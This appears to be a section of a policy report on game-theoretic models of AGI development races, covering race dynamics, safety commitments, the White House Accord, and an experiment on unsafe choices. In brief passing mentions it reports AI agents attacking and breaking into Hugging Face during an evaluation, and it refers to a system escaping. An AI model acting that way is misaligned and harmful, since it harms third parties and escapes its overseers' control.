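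According to *Racing to the precipice*, extra developers and extra enmity are most dangerous when risk-taking matters more than skill. The same is true in the simple version, where doubling the range of skill would lower the risks in the bottom row for developers that know their own skill from 67% to 33% with two developers and from 83% to 67% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capabilities also raises the danger. A simple explanation is that a developer that knows it is weak cuts its safety precautions to stay in contention, which pushes stronger developers to cut theirs.

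If Alder publicly commits to full care, this can make its rival Birch more careful too. Suppose they are the only two developers, neither knows its skill, and enmity is 1. Without the commitment, both choose a care level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. With it, Birch's best reply is to raise its care to about 0.82, because it can then win two times in three with fewer shortcuts. The risk falls to about 12%. Birch doesn't respond to Alder's restraint by taking less care, because it also loses everything in a disaster.

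When one developer commits to full care, the reduction in risk shrinks quickly as the number of developers grows. With three developers, the commitment lowers the risk from 67% to 50%. With five, it lowers the risk only from 80% to 75%, because the other four still compete with one another. A rule requiring full care from everyone would bring the risk to zero in both cases.

### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

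*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models developers who divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a developer's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. When more developers share the same total money and chips, they shift towards speed, which makes AGI more dangerous.

In the model, each developer also expects to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of developers is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but developers keep racing. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a developer whether or not it took part, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. A chief executive could therefore believe the race is a mistake and still have a selfish reason to continue.

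Giving each developer more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner on average, but the effect on danger depends on how many developers there are. Below the critical number, extra resources can make AGI safer because developers can do more safety work alongside their capability work. Extra resources make AGI more dangerous when the number of developers is above that point. A limit on chips could therefore make AGI more dangerous when there are few developers. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

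Harris School of Public Policy (2026) reports that rivals should slow down if one developer can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously and investing more in safety, which can leave every developer better off. A promise that the company can quietly drop isn't enough. A government project that put safety first could also encourage private developers to be more careful. An additional developer therefore doesn't always make the race worse, if its reason for taking part differs from the others'.

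The model also offers an explanation for why companies build AI quickly while calling for regulation. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita says that developers may want common constraints because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. Such a call can be both sincere and self-interested. It also takes little effort to make, so it is weak evidence of how a developer would behave if a rival held back first.

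### What a racing developer needs before it will wait

Gan's model, whose account of hazard is covered in an earlier section, quantifies the response. Gan asks how much danger a month's delay must prevent before a developer will accept the delay.

Suppose there are $N$ equal developers. If none of them causes a catastrophe, each keeps a business of a certain value, and one also wins a commercial prize. Each developer's system accounts for $1/N$ of the total danger. Let $V$, the value of a month, be the reduction in total danger if every developer takes a month longer.

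If one developer alone takes a month longer, it avoids only $V/N$ of hazard. It pays for this in two ways. It gets its money a month later, which costs it the monthly discount rate $r$, and it becomes less likely to win the prize. This second cost is $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$, where $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain and $\kappa$ measures how strongly the odds depend on arriving early. The developer accepts the month only if the hazard avoided is at least as large as the two costs together. Multiplying both sides by $N$ gives

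$$V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

Under a common rule, all the developers wait together. Nobody's odds of winning change, and their joint decision counts all of the hazard. The month is then worth accepting if

$$V \ge r.$$

Gan sets $r$ at 0.25% a month, $\pi$ at one half and $\kappa$ at 0.075, which means a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. With three developers, the hurdle is 8.3% a month, 33 times as high as under a common rule. The contest for the prize adds about 7.5 percentage points, each developer ignoring most of the danger it creates adds 0.5, and ordinary impatience adds 0.25.

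The next table shows how developers respond to these hurdles. The research share is the part of their computing power they use to make AI more capable, and the risk is the chance of catastrophe during the takeoff.

| Developers | Hurdle per month | Research share | Length of takeoff | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
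| Four, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% risk for three developers is still the AI Futures Project's judgement, and Gan chose $\kappa$ so that three racing developers would put exactly half their computing power into research. The other risks in the table come from the model. Going from three developers to two changes the risk much more than going from three to four, partly because four developers already do as much research as the model allows.

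In these figures, the total danger at any given speed is the same for every number of developers, so the increase comes entirely from how developers behave. Gan also tries the more natural assumption that each new developer adds its own danger. Developers may then race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case he calculated, from one developer to five.

### One developer's restraint compared with a common rule

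Gan then holds one of three developers to a lower research share and lets the other two respond. The table compares the result with a rule that holds all three to the same share.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one holds back | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

If one developer almost stops, its rivals slow down somewhat and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. Gan emphasises that this is only 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. Still, 18 percentage points would be a very large reduction from persuading a single company, and it contradicts the claim that rivals cancel the effect.

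Most of the fall in risk, however, happens because one of the three sources of danger has almost disappeared. If the rivals had kept their research share at 50%, the risk would still have dropped to about 61%. Their slowdown accounts for only the last four or five points, and it delays first arrival by about two months, from 18 to 20.

The result therefore depends on Gan's assumption that the dangers add up across developers, as in the every-system case. If only the first system mattered, removing Alder would not by itself reduce the danger, because Birch and Cedar would still build their systems. The risk would then fall from 75% to about 70% because Birch and Cedar would work more slowly.

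The comparison also favors the common rule, because the rule in the bottom row postpones arrival by more than four years. If the rule could add no more than 12 months, the developers would choose a research share of 7.7% and the risk would be 47%. That is 10 percentage points lower than the 57% risk when one developer almost stops, compared with 51 points lower under the longer delay.

Rivals don't always slow down in this model. Two effects pull in opposite directions when Alder holds back. Birch becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to be careful. But as Birch's chance of winning rises towards one half, each extra month of speed also changes that chance by more, which is a reason to hurry. For a small amount of restraint among equal developers, Gan finds that rivals slow down if

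$$\frac{\Pi}{B} > N(N-2),$$

where $\Pi$ is the prize and $B$ is the value each developer keeps whether or not it wins. If the ratio is smaller than this, they speed up.

With two developers, the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three, the prize has to be more than three times the value each developer keeps, with four more than eight times, and with five more than fifteen times. This fits the simple race above, where one developer's restraint worked best with a single rival. Gan's main example has three developers and a prize of exactly three times the value kept, so a little restraint changes nothing, and the rivals slow down only when the restraint is large.

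### When every developer does more safety work

In Gan's game, safety work takes 5% of each developer's computing power. If every developer has to raise this to 25%, the race gets faster. More safety knowledge reduces the danger ahead, so developers have less reason to wait. They put all their remaining computing power into research, leaving none for customers. The risk still falls from 75% to 54%, because the extra safety work more than makes up for the extra speed.

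More productive safety research has a similar effect. If developers learned a quarter more from each month of it, the risk would fall to 63% at their old speed. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. Across the cases Gan tried, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

So rivals can weaken the effect of safety work without cancelling it. But the calculation raises safety effort at every developer at the same time, so it doesn't show how Birch would respond if only Alder became safer. Someone trying to persuade a single company needs to know that response.

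### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the US president. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, although its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

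Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed. A company gains as much from being early as it did before signing. Making the four steps compulsory would not change this, because none of them limits speed. The audits could still lower the risk by raising safety effort or making it more productive, within the limits just described. The model can't show how well the audits would work.

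A voluntary pledge on speed would also fail in the model without enforcement, because if every developer slowed to the pace of the common rule, each would gain by speeding up again. In practice, several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence on how effective these are over the long term.

Competitors that agree to slow down together may break competition law, even if they don't agree on prices. Gan thinks that standards for safety and the pace of research differ from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that exempting them would be harmless. A common binding rule also gives each developer a reason to cheat secretly, since one that sped up unnoticed would improve its odds against rivals that followed the rule.

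Gan finds one other way to end the race. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. The developers would then choose the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, they would publish late or keep some findings private, and foreign rivals would read whatever they did publish. Publication would also shorten leads, so although it removes a reason to race, one developer's delay would gain little with the next developer right behind.

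### How far to trust the numbers

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one research share for the whole takeoff, so it can't speed up if a rival falls behind or slow down if another agrees to wait. Developers also start equal and earn nothing from customers during the takeoff. Real developers differ from the modeled ones in all these respects, and Gan acknowledges that observable leads, unequal developers and changing strategies could alter the results.

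The results also depend on the assumed risk at full speed. If that risk is 25% instead of 75%, the hurdle for three racing developers is about seven times the hurdle under a common rule, down from 33 times. The common rule then lowers the risk from 25% to about 4%. If the risk at full speed is below roughly 12%, no value of $\kappa$ makes three developers choose the research share that Gan assumes. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are lower than that, so the model in this form doesn't cover many researchers' estimates.

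It also no longer holds if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. With a nine-month takeoff, a developer whose rivals put half their computing power into research would do better by nearly stopping or by going as fast as possible. Small changes in the assumptions could then switch the developer's best choice from nearly stopping to going at full speed.

### Slowing down without an agreement

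In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two developers can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. The level that safety work can handle rises at a steady pace, and a disaster that ends both developers' profits becomes more likely as the leader moves further beyond that level.

Under pacing in this model, the leading developer advances to a chosen distance beyond the safety level, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. The follower keeps going at full speed. Once it catches up, both pause if they aren't too far beyond the safety level. The follower therefore uses the leader's pause to catch up, but not to get far ahead, because that would put its own profits in danger.

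Whether this happens depends on the size of the danger:

- When the danger is low, both developers go at full speed, and no equilibrium of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study keeps them pacing together permanently.
- At intermediate levels, both full speed and pacing are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do.
- When the danger is high, pacing is an equilibrium and going at full speed is not.

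A small calculation shows what the developers are weighing. Let $\alpha$ be the rate at which a developer's profits grow with its own progress, $\beta$ the rate at which they shrink with its rival's, and $g$ the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the developers' top speed. If both go at full speed, their profits grow at the rate $\alpha - \beta$. If both keep to the pace of safety, they grow at $g(\alpha - \beta)$. Two developers starting level at the edge of safety therefore earn more by pacing together if the effective hazard, a kind of average danger along the full-speed path, is above

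$$(1 - g)(\alpha - \beta).$$

Suppose that profits grow by 20% a year at full speed and safety advances half as fast as the developers can. Pacing together is then more profitable if the effective hazard is above 10% a year. Most people would find a hazard of 2% a year intolerable, but it wouldn't give these two developers a financial reason to slow down, because they count only their own lost profits. If they also cared about everyone else's losses, pacing would be easier to sustain.

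Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient developers all favour pacing. But full speed can still be an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as developers can.

Persuasion is most promising in the intermediate range, where one developer's visible restraint might move both from full speed to pacing by changing what they expect of each other. Both outcomes can last in the model, but it doesn't describe how developers would move from one to the other. A developer that has gone at full speed for years may need more than a six-week pause to convince its rival that it has changed.

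Pacing is harder to sustain when developers can hide their progress, because a developer that works in private for several months can build a larger lead before its rival responds. OpenAI, for example, had o3 for nearly four months before releasing it. Independent evaluators with access to unreleased models could shorten the period in which a developer can break its word unnoticed. This part of the model assumes that a hidden system creates no danger until the developer deploys it. That assumption is too optimistic, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal evaluation.

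The model includes only two developers, so it can't show what a third would do. With three, a leader that paused would have to trust both followers to stop when they caught up, and one careless follower might make the others resume.

### Deploying AI at an expected loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025, presents the most pessimistic of these models. The model begins with the race already under way, when two players must each decide whether to deploy AGI now or let the other deploy it first.

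Let $V$ be the value of the AGI, $p$ the chance that it is safe, $I$ the cost of deploying it, and $D$ the cost of a catastrophe to each player. If the winner takes everything, the player that deploys first can expect

$$pV - (1-p)D - I,$$

and the one that waits can expect

$$-(1-p)D.$$

The expected loss from a catastrophe, $(1-p)D$, is the same in both, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying first is therefore better whenever $pV$ exceeds $I$, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

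Suppose the AGI is worth 50, costs 10 to deploy and has an 80% chance of being safe, and each player would lose 500 in a catastrophe. Alder expects to lose 70 if it deploys first and 100 if it lets Birch do so. It therefore deploys, although both would be better off if neither did. If each player would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe instead, Alder would expect to lose 170 by deploying first and 200 by letting Birch do so, so it would still deploy. The paper uses the term "suicide region" for the range of cases in which players deploy at an expected loss. This region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

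If Alder thinks Birch's system has only a 70% chance of being safe, waiting looks even worse, with an expected loss of 150. So the developer most worried about catastrophe may also be the most determined to finish first, if it trusts itself more than its rival. The paper calls this extra motive the "saviour premium".

Conversely, evidence that a rival is careful could slow a developer down. If Alder thought that Birch's system had a 90% chance of being safe, it would expect to lose only 50 by waiting, and it would let Birch go first. When Alder publishes its safety tests or lets outside evaluators in, it may reduce both its own risk and Birch's fear of losing to it.

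The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if Alder waits, Birch deploys at once with the same chance of disaster, so Alder's waiting achieves nothing. If Birch also waited, or used the time for more safety work, Alder's waiting would lower the danger and the two terms would no longer cancel. The model therefore shows why a developer wouldn't wait if it expected its rival to go ahead, but gives no evidence that the rival would do so.

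*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a different result because the players in its model choose before the race begins. If they would lose more from a catastrophe than they would gain from being first, restraint by both is stable. A large danger therefore deters players who can still agree not to start, but not players who are certain that the other is about to deploy.

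The paper suggests two ways to eliminate the suicide region. One is to make whoever deploys first liable for the damage, a cost that a player can avoid by waiting. The paper argues that this threat would deter developers even though nobody could collect the money after human extinction, because a developer can't rule out a smaller disaster after which courts still function. The other is to share the AGI's value. In the example, Alder would no longer want to deploy first if the player that came second received at least 37.5% of that value.

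The paper also predicts that smaller disasters will not deter developers, because the winner would still take everything. The first evidence is mixed. OpenAI paused some of its work after its agents attacked Hugging Face, but soon resumed training and releasing models.

### People in an artificial race

Experiments can test whether people respond to rivals as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to play companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, which tied players split.

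Choosing Unsafe put only the player who chose it at risk. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything earned in the race, depending on the version of the game. A player who had chosen Unsafe half the time had half that risk.

The analysis covered 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 choices after the first round. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time both when the maximum risk was 60% and when it was 90%, although the researchers had predicted that they would play more safely at 90%. In the 10% version, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference. A separate test of each person's willingness to gamble did not predict their choices.

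The opponent's previous choice was a better predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. In a simple analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 70% of the time after the opponent did.

This may overstate how much people copied each other, because some pairs may have played aggressively throughout. The statistical method the researchers chose in advance allows for lasting differences between pairs. With it, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high for a player who had just chosen Safe, and the result fell just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.057$). Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the opponent's influence only after their main predictions had failed, and they caution that their estimates don't isolate cause and effect.

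The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is even weaker. In one version of the analysis, players who were ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. In a simpler version, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

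If people do copy their opponents, one player's restraint should encourage restraint in the other, which would support the models in which rivals slow down. But these players couldn't harm each other or anyone else by being unsafe, and when both chose Unsafe they each earned twice as much in that round as when both chose Safe. The experiment therefore leaves out the shared catastrophe that gives developers in the models a reason to hold back. It also had only two players in each race, so it didn't test whether people respond less to one rival when there are several.

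### Why the models disagree

| Model | When developers choose | How rivals respond to one developer's restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, simple version above | Once | They take more care, but much less so when there are many of them |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Once | They slow down if the commitment is credible |
| Gan | Once, for the whole takeoff | They slow down or speed up, depending on the prize and the number of developers |
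| Fudenberg and Koh | Continuously | They match it if the danger is high enough and exploit it if the danger is low |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | At the moment of deployment | They deploy first |

The main disagreement is about whether a developer can make itself safer by slowing down. If Birch's own haste adds to the danger it faces, Alder's restraint lets Birch be careful without losing. But Birch has no such reason to wait if it believes that another developer will deploy a dangerous system whatever Birch does. A developer's response to a rival's pause could therefore depend on how close it thinks the other rivals are. Besides arriving soon after the developer that delays, additional rivals can convince each remaining developer that its own care would make no difference.

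The timing of decisions explains why information is harmful in one model and helpful in another. When developers choose only once, knowing about a strong rival can push them to take more risks, and they can't reward a rival for slowing down. Developers who can respond to each other continuously need information to know whether a rival is keeping its word. Real developers often revise their plans, which favours openness, but they can't easily undo a year of spending on chips or a system's escape.

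The prize matters in every model, but its effect varies. In the preemption model, a winner-takes-all race is the most dangerous, and sharing the prize reduces the danger. In Gan's model, a larger prize makes every developer race harder, but it also makes rivals more likely to slow down when one developer holds back, because they then have more to lose. So in a very competitive industry, developers may rarely hold back, but rivals may reciprocate when one does.

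None of these models estimates how real developers respond to each other. Gan set the strength of the contest to give a speed he had already assumed, and the other models use general assumptions about profits and danger. Estimating the response would require knowing how much computing power each developer put into research before and after a rival held back, and developers keep those figures private. A change would also be hard to detect unless the developer held back for long enough, and for reasons that didn't alarm its rivals too.
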